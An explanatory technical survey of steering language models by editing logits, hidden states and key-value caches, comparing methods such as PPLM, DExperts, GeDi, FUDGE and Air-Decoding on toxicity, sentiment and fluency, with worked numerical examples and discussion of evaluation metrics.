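# Steering language models by editing hidden states and word probabilities, with KL-divergence limits to keep text coherent

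## How a language model picks its next word, and how an edit is measured

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. It writes by choosing one of those words, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Steering a model means changing what it writes, for example to make it less toxic or more positive, or to keep it on a topic. People mostly do this by rewording the prompt or by training the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A third approach leaves the prompt and weights alone and edits the numbers that the model computes while it writes. An edit can change the scores that the model gives to words, or the hidden states, which are the internal vectors from which the model computes those scores.

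*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) presented PPLM, an early system of this sort that later studies used as a baseline. It requires no retraining, and the user can adjust the strength of the edit. However, strong edits tend to make the text repetitive or ungrammatical. The usual safeguard penalises an edit for moving the word probabilities far from those of the base model (the model before any edit), as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

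### One prediction, step by step

Given the prompt "The painting", the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position. Attention adds information from the text up to that point, then a small network adds the result of processing that position alone. The running total after any layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

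In each layer's attention step, the model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. It also computes a query vector for the newest token and compares it with all the keys so far. The better a key matches the query, the more of that key's value goes into the newest token's hidden state. Later tokens don't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the program stores and reuses them for each new token instead of running the whole text through the model again.

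After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state of "painting" by the output matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. Suppose the hidden state held only two numbers, 2 and 1 (real ones hold hundreds or thousands). If the column for "of" contains 1.2 and 0.6, the logit of "of" is 2 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0. If the column for "good" contains 0.1 and 0.9, its logit is 1.1. Dathathri and colleagues, however, use "logit vector" to mean the final hidden state.

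Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(w) = exp(logit of w) / sum of exp(logit of v) over all tokens v

Suppose the vocabulary has only five words, with logits of 3.0 for "of", 2.7 for "is", 2.3 for "shows", 1.1 for "good" and 0.7 for "bad". Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04.

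The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, usually after discarding the unlikely ones. Dathathri and colleagues kept the ten most probable tokens at each step, a method called top-k sampling. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a study of toxic output, instead used nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, here 0.9.

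Each drawn token becomes part of the text, and the model has no step for removing it. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it. If the draw yields "good", the next prediction has to continue "The painting good". The new token also gets its own keys and values at every layer, and every later token can attend to them, so one bad draw affects the rest of the passage.

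### Where an edit can enter

The attribute is the property that someone wants in the text or wants kept out of it, such as positive sentiment, toxicity or a topic like science. An attribute word signals the attribute by itself. For positive sentiment, "good" is an attribute word but "of" is not. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same prompt, "The painting", to show the difficulty. The word "good" carries the sentiment but does not fit the sentence right after "The painting".

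The simplest edit adds something to the logits. Let it add 1 to the logit of "good", multiplied by a number that the user chooses, the control strength. At strength 0 nothing changes and the base model is back. At strength 1 the probability of "good" rises from 0.06 to 0.15, at strength 2 to 0.32 and at strength 4 to 0.78. The other words lose in proportion, although the edit never touched their logits, because softmax has to make everything add up to 1. At strength 2 the vocabulary looks like this:

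| Next token | Base logit | Base probability | Edited logit | Edited probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | 3.0 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.29 |
| is | 2.7 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.22 |
| shows | 2.3 | 0.20 | 2.3 | 0.14 |
| good | 1.1 | 0.06 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| bad | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.03 |

The sampling rule can magnify such an edit. Under nucleus sampling with a probability threshold of 0.6, the base model keeps only "of" and "is", so it never picks "good". The edited model keeps "good" and "of", and picks "good" slightly more than half the time.

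An edit can also be made one step earlier, to the final hidden state, but it then can't change one word's logit alone. Raising the second of the two numbers above from 1 to 2 increases the logit of "good" by 0.9 and that of "of" by 0.6, because both words' columns in the output matrix use that number. Edits to the logits or the final hidden state affect later predictions only through the token drawn, because the model computes no keys or values from either.

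An edit at an inner layer does not have that limit. The common recipe, in the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a steering vector and α is the control strength. All the layers above then work on the altered state, and the keys and values they compute from it are stored and used in processing later tokens. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that an edit repeated at every token can build up in this way, across layers and over time, until a small change becomes a large one. They offer this as the intuition behind their method rather than as a measured result.

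Their method uses the remaining entry point, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. It edits them once, after the model has processed the prompt, and makes no further edits during generation. PPLM also edits stored keys and values, but it computes a new edit at every generation step. Both methods change the information that later tokens draw from the prompt without changing the prompt's words.

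Control strengths can't be compared directly across methods. A strength of 3 might multiply a list of word scores in one system and a vector of arbitrary length in another, so the only way to tell whether 3 is large is to look at its effect on the text.

### Measuring the attribute

For sentiment and topic, researchers usually train a separate classifier and report the share of texts it assigns to the intended class. For toxicity, most older results rely on a single tool, Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Studies commonly count any text scoring above 0.5 as toxic.

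A model that samples its words writes something different each time, so a single score per prompt is not very informative. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations for each prompt and computed two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or higher. For GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity was 0.51, close to the 0.5 threshold, and toxicity probability was 0.48.

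Both figures grow with the number of draws. Gehman and colleagues drew only ten continuations per prompt from PPLM because each took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. The worst of ten is on average less toxic than the worst of 25, so their comparison makes PPLM look better than it should by some unknown amount. The toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that the classifier labels toxic, does not grow with the number of draws.

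Gehman and colleagues checked the toxicity score against their own judgement and found 88% agreement on 100 human-written documents but 80% on 100 texts from GPT-2, the kind of text that matters here. They also interpreted the score as a probability of toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reject that interpretation because Jigsaw normalised the scores on an even mix of toxic and non-toxic comments, which no real body of text resembles.

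Jigsaw retrained the classifier, sometimes without announcing it, which makes toxicity scores hard to compare across papers. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, the number above the toxic threshold fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The expected maximum toxicity of one detoxification method fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, though its outputs had not changed. Toxicity scores are therefore safe to compare only within a study that scored everything at once. Such rescoring will be impossible after December 31, 2026, the last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

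### Measuring the text

A text is fluent if it reads as natural, grammatical language, and coherent if it also makes sense as a whole and fits its prompt. No automatic metric measures either quality directly.

Perplexity, the usual proxy for fluency, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A token's perplexity is one divided by the probability the scoring model gives it, so a token with probability 0.40 has a perplexity of 2.5, and one with probability 0.06 has a perplexity of about 17. A text's perplexity is the geometric mean of these values over all its tokens. Lower counts as better, although dull repetition can also score low. The score also depends on which model is used to compute it. Dathathri and colleagues scored GPT-2's output with the older GPT. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2 large, which also generated the text in one of their set-ups, and a model tends to give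 its own output low perplexity.

Distinct-n measures repetition by dividing the number of different n-grams (runs of n tokens) by the total number of n-grams. Dathathri and colleagues trace it to *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), in which Li, Galley and colleagues tried to stop chat systems from answering "I don't know" so often. The text "the painting is good and the painting is good" has nine words, five of them different, so its Distinct-1 is about 0.56. Five of its eight adjacent word pairs are different, so its Distinct-2 is about 0.63.

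*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) shows that longer texts get lower Distinct scores even when the writing is equally varied. Pooling many samples before counting also lowers the score. Dathathri and colleagues noted that one rival model scored higher because they took fewer samples from it. Because of these effects, a difference of a few hundredths between scores in two papers probably means nothing.

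The remaining option is to ask people to rate the text. Dathathri and colleagues had three annotators rate each sample's fluency from 1 to 5. Unedited GPT-2 averaged 3.60 in their topic experiments and 3.54 in their sentiment experiments, so an edited GPT-2 should be compared with a score of about 3.6 rather than 5. Zhong and colleagues used the same scale and added a rating for how well the text fits its prompt, which comes closer to measuring coherence.

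Recent studies often use another language model to rate the text. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used one to score fluency as 0, 1 or 2, then rated about 1,200 of the same texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them. The model and the humans gave the same fluency score to 1,004 texts and differed by two points on only 15. That agreement seems good enough for comparing methods, but hardly for detecting small differences between them.

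### KL divergence

All the measures so far apply to finished text. KL divergence applies to the probabilities before any draw. Write p for the base model's distribution over the next token and q for the edited model's. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = sum over all tokens w of q(w) × ln( q(w) / p(w) )

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of each token's new probability divided by its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. In the table above, "good" contributes 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.06), or 0.54. The four other words became less likely, so their logarithms are negative, and they contribute −0.09, −0.07, −0.05 and −0.01. The sum is 0.32 nats, the unit for divergences calculated with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

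KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Weighting by the base model's probabilities instead gives KL(p ‖ q) = 0.20 for the same pair. The large increase in the probability of "good" now adds little to the total because the base model gives that word a low probability.

The asymmetry is extreme when an edit bans a word. Suppose an edit bans "good" and redistributes its probability of 0.06 among the other words in proportion to their original probabilities. KL(q ‖ p) is then only 0.06, but KL(p ‖ q) is infinite because the edited model can never produce a word that the base model sometimes does.

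The divergence for a whole passage is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the texts that the edited model would write. The formula uses only probabilities, so if the edit had raised a grammatical word from 0.06 to 0.32 instead of "good", the divergence would still have been 0.32.

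## Adding scores to the output logits

The simplest way to steer a model is to take a list of attribute words and add the same number, d, to the logit of each one at every step. The effect depends on m, the total probability that the base model gives to the listed words at that step. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding d multiplies the weight of each listed word by exp(d). The weight of the whole list grows from m to m·exp(d), while the weight of all other words stays at 1 − m. Dividing by the new total gives the list's new probability:

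m·exp(d) / (1 − m + m·exp(d))

Adding d to the logit of every listed word multiplies the odds of drawing one of them by exp(d), whatever the context. With d = 3, exp(d) is about 20. If the listed words had a total probability m of 0.05 before the edit, their new probability is 1.00 / (0.95 + 1.00), or about 0.51. If m was 0.001, it is 0.020 / (0.999 + 0.020), or about 0.02. The KL divergence at each step depends only on d and the value of m at that step.

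Both cases can occur in the same sentence. Suppose a positive word has a probability of 0.05 after "The painting is" and 0.001 after "The painting of the man in", where it doesn't fit. Adding a bias of 3 to the logits of positive words raises these probabilities to about 0.5 and 0.02. A misplaced positive word is still rare at any one position, but it is 20 times more likely than before, and a text has many such positions. In a passage with 20 of them, the chance of at least one misplaced word rises from 2% to 33%.

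Raising d makes this worse. With d = 6, the model samples a listed word 96% of the time where the words fit and 29% of the time where they don't. The bias is the same whatever text came before, so only the base model's probabilities keep the words out of places where they don't fit, and a large enough d overrides those probabilities.

### Blocklists and learned shifts

A blocklist is the limiting case in which d is minus infinity. The listed words get a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the other words are multiplied by 1/(1 − m), which is close to 1 when m is small. Gehman and colleagues applied a public list of profanity, slurs and swearwords to GPT-2 this way. Many words span several tokens, so their filter blocks only the token that would complete a listed word. The model can still write the first part of the word but then has to continue it differently.

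They also tested a vocabulary shift, which gives every token two learned numbers, one for its association with toxic text and one for non-toxic text. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only these numbers, using the most and least toxic documents in a large collection of web pages. The training adjusted the numbers so that adding them to the logits helped GPT-2 predict each kind of document. During generation, the program multiplies each token's non-toxic number by a control strength of 3 and adds the result to the token's logit. Each token gets the same addition at every position.

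The comparison used 100,000 prompts, each the first half of a sentence from the web, about 22,000 of them toxic. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Gehman and colleagues also tested PPLM and a version of GPT-2 they had further trained on about 150,000 of the least toxic web documents.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
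|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unedited | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Blocklist | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary shift | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| PPLM | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Further training | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The blocklist achieved very little. With it, 43% of the non-toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation, even though Perspective API relies heavily on swearwords and slurs and so should, if anything, favour a method that removes them. The vocabulary shift did slightly better than the blocklist on non-toxic prompts and about as well on toxic ones. PPLM has the lowest scores in the table, but its ten continuations per prompt gave it an advantage, and it sampled from only the ten most probable tokens. It also ran on a larger GPT-2, which probably matters less, because the two sizes were about equally toxic without edits.

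Word scores can miss a threat that comes from the combination of words. In one published sample, the prompt is a complaint about "idiots" who won't stop until they make you rage, and the model with the vocabulary shift continues it with "time for both of them to be stabbed". The continuation contains no swearword, and most of its words are ordinary. Gehman and colleagues also found 327 prompts for which every model in the study, edited or not, wrote at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but some were innocuous and contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of".

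At strength 3, the vocabulary shift raised perplexity on held-out web text from 18.04 to 19.00, a small loss in quality by this measure. However, the test covers only how well the edited model predicts text that people wrote. Each prediction follows well-formed human writing, so the test can't detect what happens after the edited model samples a misplaced word of its own.

### Shifting towards related words

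Boosting a word does nothing to steer the sentence towards a place where that word fits. Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, addressed this by also boosting words with similar meanings. Their rule is

new score of v = log p(v) + λ × max(0, similarity of v to the keyword)

Here λ is the control strength, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between two word vectors from GloVe, a published set in which words with related meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The keyword has a similarity of 1 with itself, so a strength of 10 adds 10 to its log-probability. It adds 6 for a word with a similarity of 0.6 and nothing for an unrelated word. Log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant, so adding these amounts to the logits gives the same result.

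In one hard test, GPT-2 large wrote 90 tokens from a blank start, and the test measured how many of five unrelated keywords appeared. Almost none did without steering. At strength 10, 52% of the keywords appeared when only they were boosted, and 73% when related words were boosted too. Perplexity was about 45 in both cases, compared with 35 for unsteered text. At strength 20, the shares rose to 84% and 95%, but the text got much worse. Boosting only the keywords raised perplexity to 226 and the share of repeated four-token runs to 33%, from 2.4% without steering. Boosting related words as well resulted in a perplexity of 99 and a repetition share of 13%.

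The probability formula explains why so much changes between these two strengths. For a keyword with a base probability of one in a million, a bias of 10 raises the probability to about 2%. A bias of 20 raises it to 99.8%, which leaves the base model with almost no influence on the choice.

Pascual and colleagues then started from a strength of 5 and raised it as the text grew longer, to guarantee that every keyword appeared. In one variant, they pushed towards all the remaining keywords at once instead of boosting each word by its similarity to the closest remaining keyword. Perplexity improved from 58 to 40, but repetition rose from 3.5% to 30%, which shows that perplexity can be misleading on its own.

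In a small study with ten news articles, readers found text with forced keywords about as fluent and natural as GPT-2's ordinary output. Gentle steering can therefore preserve most of the text's fluency and naturalness, at least for keywords. Pascual and colleagues suggested that negative similarities could steer text away from toxicity, but did not test this.

### Scores that depend on the text so far

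If a model continues the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" with "her", the sentence probably describes an assault, but if it continues with "his", the man may just be taking his coat. A blocklist would not include "her", because a model that could never write that word would be of little use.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used this example to motivate a method that computes new word scores at every step. It runs two additional language models next to the base model, an expert trained on text with the wanted attribute and an anti-expert trained on text with the unwanted one. All three read the same text so far, and the method combines their logits:

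new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

This multiplies each token's base probability by (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^α and then rescales. If the expert gives "her" a probability of 0.2 and the anti-expert gives it 0.4, then at α = 2 the method multiplies the word's base probability by 0.25 before rescaling. After a different prompt, the two models may give "her" similar probabilities, and the method then barely changes the word's probability.

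The method also guards against ungrammatical words. Before adding the difference, it applies nucleus sampling to the base model's probabilities and discards every token outside the nucleus. These tokens can't be chosen even if the expert gives them a high probability.

For toxicity, Liu and colleagues made both extra models by training GPT-2 further on human-labelled online comments, about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic. They steered GPT-2 large at α = 2, generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and measured perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL. Their baselines included GeDi, which reweights words with an attribute classifier.

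| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unedited | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| Non-toxic expert on its own | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small extra models | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 |
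| DExperts, large extra models | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |

DExperts cut toxicity probability by about three quarters, and with the large expert and anti-expert models, perplexity rose only from 25 to 32. Most of the benefit seems to come from the contrast between the two models. The expert alone produced text nearly as toxic as GPT-2's and less fluent, while the anti-expert alone lowered toxicity substantially but doubled perplexity.

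PPLM, which had the lowest scores in the earlier comparison, made almost no difference here. Liu and colleagues used a larger base model, a retrained classifier and more continuations per prompt, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

Human raters noticed a smaller improvement. In paired comparisons, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. This is consistent with the automatic scores because the raters compared single random continuations, most of which were probably harmless with either method, whereas toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25.

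The same two extra models also worked on a small version of GPT-3, whose public interface revealed only the 100 most probable tokens. They reduced its toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. Good extra models also need little training data. With about 650 toxic comments, the method roughly matched GeDi.

Steering sentiment increased perplexity more. At α = 3.2, the share of positive continuations after neutral prompts rose from 50% to 94%, while perplexity rose from 29 to 46. After prompts that GPT-2 had continued only negatively, 36% of DExperts' continuations were positive. Using an anti-expert alone produced only 4%, so steering away from negative text does not reliably produce positive text.

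The main practical drawback is having to train and run two more models. Trache (2026) avoided the training in *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. He ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with three contexts: the normal prompt, one describing a careful and respectful assistant, and one describing a hostile assistant. The second and third runs replaced the expert and anti-expert.

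Trache compared the toxicity scores of each generated answer with those of an answer that a real user had accepted. At α = 2.2, the average gap between them shrank by 13%, while perplexity and accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by less than 1%. But at α = 0.25, the gap grew by 9%. This is modest evidence, because a smaller gap does not necessarily mean less toxic text and the result depends entirely on Perspective API. The thesis also notes that a system that suppresses all explicit terms for body parts becomes less useful, since a patient may need them to describe a symptom.

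### A score table from labelled text

An, Park and colleagues (2026) returned to one fixed score per token in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*. Their method, SWAI, computes the scores from labelled text and uses no model other than the base model.

Suppose the goal is polite text. SWAI counts how often each token occurs in polite texts and how often it occurs in all the other texts. It adds 1% of the token's total count to both numbers, so that a token missing from one side doesn't get an infinite score. Then it computes

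s = ln(odds of the token in polite texts) − ln(odds of the token in other texts)

and divides s by its standard error, which is approximately the square root of (1/count in polite texts + 1/count in other texts). The division lowers the scores of rare tokens. Take two collections of 10,000 tokens each. A token that occurs 50 times in the first and 10 times in the second has a score of about 4.7. One that occurs five times and once has almost the same s, but a score of only 1.5, because so few occurrences could easily be chance.

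At each generation step, SWAI takes the base model's 100 most probable tokens, ranks them by their scores in the table and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top 50. The scores affect only the ranking, so among those 50, a token with a score of 40 gets the same 1.5 as one with a score of 2. If the 50 tokens had a combined probability of 0.30, this raises it to 0.66.

SWAI's fixed limit of 100 candidates is looser than the nucleus in DExperts, which may shrink to a few tokens where grammar leaves little choice. SWAI's small bias probably protects grammar more than this limit does. It multiplies the odds of the favoured tokens by 4.5, whereas a bias of 3 would multiply them by 20.

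An and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, using GPT-4o to judge whether each text had the intended property. For three reading levels, the 8B model's text matched the intended level in 85% of cases with SWAI and 37% with a prompt alone, and perplexity fell from 12.0 to 8.9. For politeness, accuracy rose from 57% to 77%, but perplexity also rose, from 18.6 to 25.9. DExperts reached 69% with a perplexity of 15.6, so SWAI was more accurate but produced less predictable text.

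Prompting was a weak baseline in these tests because neither Llama model had been trained to follow instructions. It is unclear whether SWAI would add much to a model that follows them well. Human readers recognised the intended reading level less often than GPT-4o did. They identified it in 78% of elementary texts, 63% of intermediate ones and 73% of advanced ones, still far above the one in three expected by chance.

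Accuracy depends on which score each token gets. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they aimed for elementary text but used the table for advanced text, accuracy fell from 92% to 10%.

The bias is useful only within a narrow range of strengths. On reading level, a bias of 1.0 gave 65% accuracy and 1.5 gave 85%, while 2.0 and 2.5 did worse than 1.5. An and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of fluency and coherence. That is plausible, but for these settings they didn't report perplexity, only accuracy and F1, which measure how well the texts matched their targets. They also penalised repeated runs of tokens during decoding, which would hide repetition, one of the usual signs that an edit is too strong.

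The toxicity test is hard to compare with the older ones because it measured how often a text matched its target label, and the target was sometimes toxic text. SWAI matched the label in 78% of cases and DExperts in 77%, but DExperts had higher recall (58% against 38%). An and colleagues did not report perplexity for this test or how much SWAI lowers the toxicity of ordinary output.

In the score table for toxicity, the token most strongly associated with toxic text is "you", ahead of every swearword, and "her", "black" and "woman" are also among the top 50. The tokens most associated with non-toxic text include "the", "government", "million" and "percent". The labelled examples evidently differed in genre as well as toxicity, so steering towards the non-toxic class partly steers towards the vocabulary of news reports. Counting words picks up harmless words that often accompany abuse, which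 a list of swearwords can't do. But the scores ignore context, so "her" has the same score after "he grabbed" as after "he thanked".

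## Weighting words by an attribute classifier, and why strong control breaks grammar

A classifier that reads the text so far can give "her" one score after "he grabbed" and another after "he thanked". Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such a classifier with the base model. Let x be the text so far, v a candidate for the next word and a the attribute. Then

P(v | x, a) = P(v | x) × P(a | x, v) / P(a | x)

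The left side is the probability of v in texts that have the attribute. On the right, P(v | x) is the base model's probability of v, and P(a | x, v) is the probability that a text beginning with x followed by v has the attribute. The divisor is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the program rescales the results to add up to 1.

Most systems add a control strength w:

new probability of v ∝ P(v | x) × P(a | x, v)^w

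The sign ∝ means "proportional to". P(a | x, v) is the attribute weight of v, and the weights of all candidates make up the attribute distribution. The rule adds w times the logarithm of each word's attribute weight to that word's logit.

At w = 1 this is Bayes' rule. Setting w = 10 is like requiring ten independent judges to all accept the text, when each accepts it with probability P(a | x, v). Yang and Klein (2021) don't scale the classifier's output this way in *FUDGE* because doing so departs from Bayes' rule.

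### A classifier for unfinished text

An ordinary sentiment classifier is designed for complete texts, but steering requires classifying the unfinished text after every word. Yang and Klein therefore train a classifier on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the complete text. For example, a formal sentence of ten tokens supplies ten examples labelled formal. The classifier learns to predict the complete text's label from an unfinished one.

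At each step, FUDGE runs the classifier on the base model's 200 most probable candidates, multiplies each candidate's probability by the classifier's probability, and rescales the results. The limit saves time and excludes words to which the base model gives almost no probability.

Predicting the finished text helps select words that aren't on topic themselves but lead to words that are. With the topic set to space, one sample mentions a "mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. "Ship" was not on the list of space words, but it leads naturally to "Earth", which was on the list.

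Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with adding a fixed number to the logits of the listed words. GPT-2 medium wrote 420 texts on seven topics, and they counted how many different words from a separate list of related words appeared in each. FUDGE averaged 0.59 words per text, PPLM 0.48, unedited GPT-2 0.22 and the fixed addition 0.14. Human raters gave FUDGE 4.21 out of 5 for fluency and the fixed addition 2.50. The fixed addition often made the model repeat the listed words, yet its perplexity was slightly better than that of unedited GPT-2.

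Without a control strength, the effect can be small. In translations of informal Spanish conversations, FUDGE raised the average formality score only from 0.45 to 0.51, though the translations also came slightly closer to human references. Even without one, a difficult constraint can reduce fluency. When GPT-2 had to complete rhyming couplets in a fixed metre, FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with none for the unedited model, but perplexity rose from 44 to 71.

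### A classifier made from two language models

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, get the attribute probability from a class-conditional language model, which learns to write a different kind of text depending on a label in front of it. They run this model twice on the same text, once with the label for the wanted attribute and once with its opposite. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

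P(a | text) = P(text | a) / ( P(text | a) + P(text | opposite of a) )

Each run produces a probability for every word in the vocabulary, so two runs are enough to weight all the candidates. A classifier like FUDGE's has to evaluate each candidate separately. GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token on its own and 0.095 with GeDi, while PPLM took 3.1.

Comparing the two runs also removes much of what the classes share. A model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability with either label, so the word gains little from the comparison. Krause and colleagues tested this with the openings of book chapters. When the review model wrote positive continuations itself, human raters thought more than half of them resembled film reviews. The share was 2% when the model only guided GPT-2 XL, and positivity still rose from 3.18 to between 3.65 and 3.85 on a five-point scale.

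GeDi uses a control strength of 30 in most experiments. The value is this large partly because GeDi averages the evidence over the length of the text, so one word changes the attribute probability less as the text grows. GeDi also filters out candidate words with low attribute weights.

With these settings, GeDi lowered GPT-2 XL's toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3. Linguistic quality, rated from 1 to 4, rose from 3.23 to 3.44. However, Krause and colleagues always chose the most probable token and penalised repetition, which would hide some of the usual damage. At first, the detoxified texts also tended to stop mid-sentence, probably because the guide could not assign a high probability to a text being harmless until it had ended. Krause and colleagues fixed this by assuming in advance that the text was non-toxic.

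### How a high strength crowds out function words

Zhong and colleagues introduced the term attribute collapse for the rapid loss of fluency once control strength passes a critical value. Their example is the prompt "The painting". Suppose the positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" 0.03, while the negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05. Their attribute weights are then

"good": 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.909

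"of": 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.05) = 0.375

The weight of "good" is 2.4 times that of "of". The control strength w is an exponent on these weights. At w = 1, the preference for "good" is mild, and the base model's probabilities can easily outweigh it. At w = 10, the ratio is 2.4 to the tenth power, or about 6,300. If the base model gives "of" a probability of 0.40 and "good" 0.06, the steered model picks "good" about 1,000 times as often as "of".

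Sentences need function words such as "of" to be grammatical, but these words usually carry no sentiment, so they rarely get the highest attribute weights. As w grows, differences between attribute weights eventually outweigh any difference between base probabilities. Some of the thousands of words that fit badly at a given position will also have very high attribute weights. One positive text from GeDi ends in "Enchantment of enchanting Art Deco enchanting enchanting".

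FUDGE discards unlikely candidates before applying the attribute weights. Zhong and colleagues instead applied the weights first and then kept the 200 most probable tokens, so a word with almost no probability under the base model could still become a candidate.

### Compressing the attribute distribution

Their method, Air-Decoding, keeps the two class-conditional models but replaces each probability p with −1/ln(p) before comparing them. For "good", 0.1 becomes 0.434 and 0.01 becomes 0.217. For "of", 0.03 becomes 0.285 and 0.05 becomes 0.334. The new attribute weights are

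"good": 0.434 / (0.434 + 0.217) = 0.667

"of": 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.334) = 0.46

The ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.45, and at w = 10 it is about 40 instead of 7,000. Zhong and colleagues call this step attribute distribution reconstruction. With the same base probabilities as before, the odds of drawing "good" rather than "of" change as follows:

| Control strength | Odds with original weights | Odds with reconstructed weights |
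|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 13 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1,050 | 6 |

Air-Decoding also takes fewer resources to train the class-conditional models. It keeps GPT-2's weights unchanged and learns a short prefix for each class, which acts like 20 extra tokens in front of the prompt. Training each prefix takes only 5,000 example texts.

### The comparison on sentiment and topic

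In the sentiment test, GPT-2 medium generated 50 positive and 50 negative continuations for each of 15 short prompts, with 50 tokens per continuation. A separate classifier, trained on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, measured accuracy, the share of texts with the intended sentiment. GPT-2 large measured perplexity. Three annotators also rated 100 texts from 1 to 5 for attribute match, fluency and fit with the prompt.

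| Method | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Attribute rating | Fluency rating | Prompt fit rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix alone | 62.15 | 38.49 | 2.28 | 3.52 | 2.81 |
| PPLM | 69.06 | 34.89 | 2.54 | 3.56 | 3.24 |
| GeDi | 94.23 | 169.86 | 3.38 | 2.60 | 3.47 |
| DExperts | 94.74 | 51.99 | 3.51 | 3.02 | 3.46 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.82 | 26.66 | 4.03 | 3.96 | 3.85 |

Air-Decoding had the highest accuracy and the lowest perplexity of the methods, and human ratings were consistent with both results. Generating with only the appropriate prefix reached just 62% accuracy, so the contrast between the two prefixes steers much more strongly than either prefix alone.

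The gap to GeDi would probably be smaller at GeDi's original strength of 30, but Zhong and colleagues ran it at 160. Suppose the text so far is neutral, and "good" and "of" are candidates for the twentieth token, with the probabilities above. If we ignore a scaling factor that GeDi learns in training, GeDi would multiply the probability of "good" relative to "of" by about 8 at strength 30 and by about 60,000 at strength 160.

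DExperts may also have been at a disadvantage because Zhong and colleagues set the nucleus threshold to 1.0, which discards nothing. If that setting also applied to the filter DExperts uses before steering, the method lost its main protection against ungrammatical words. The table shows each method at a single strength and omits unedited GPT-2, so it can't show how much fluency each method loses for a given gain in accuracy.

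The result was similar on news topics. Air-Decoding reached 97.21% accuracy with a perplexity of 31.18, while GeDi reached 94.27% with a perplexity of 104.46. Raters scored Air-Decoding's fluency at 3.87 and GeDi's at 2.42.

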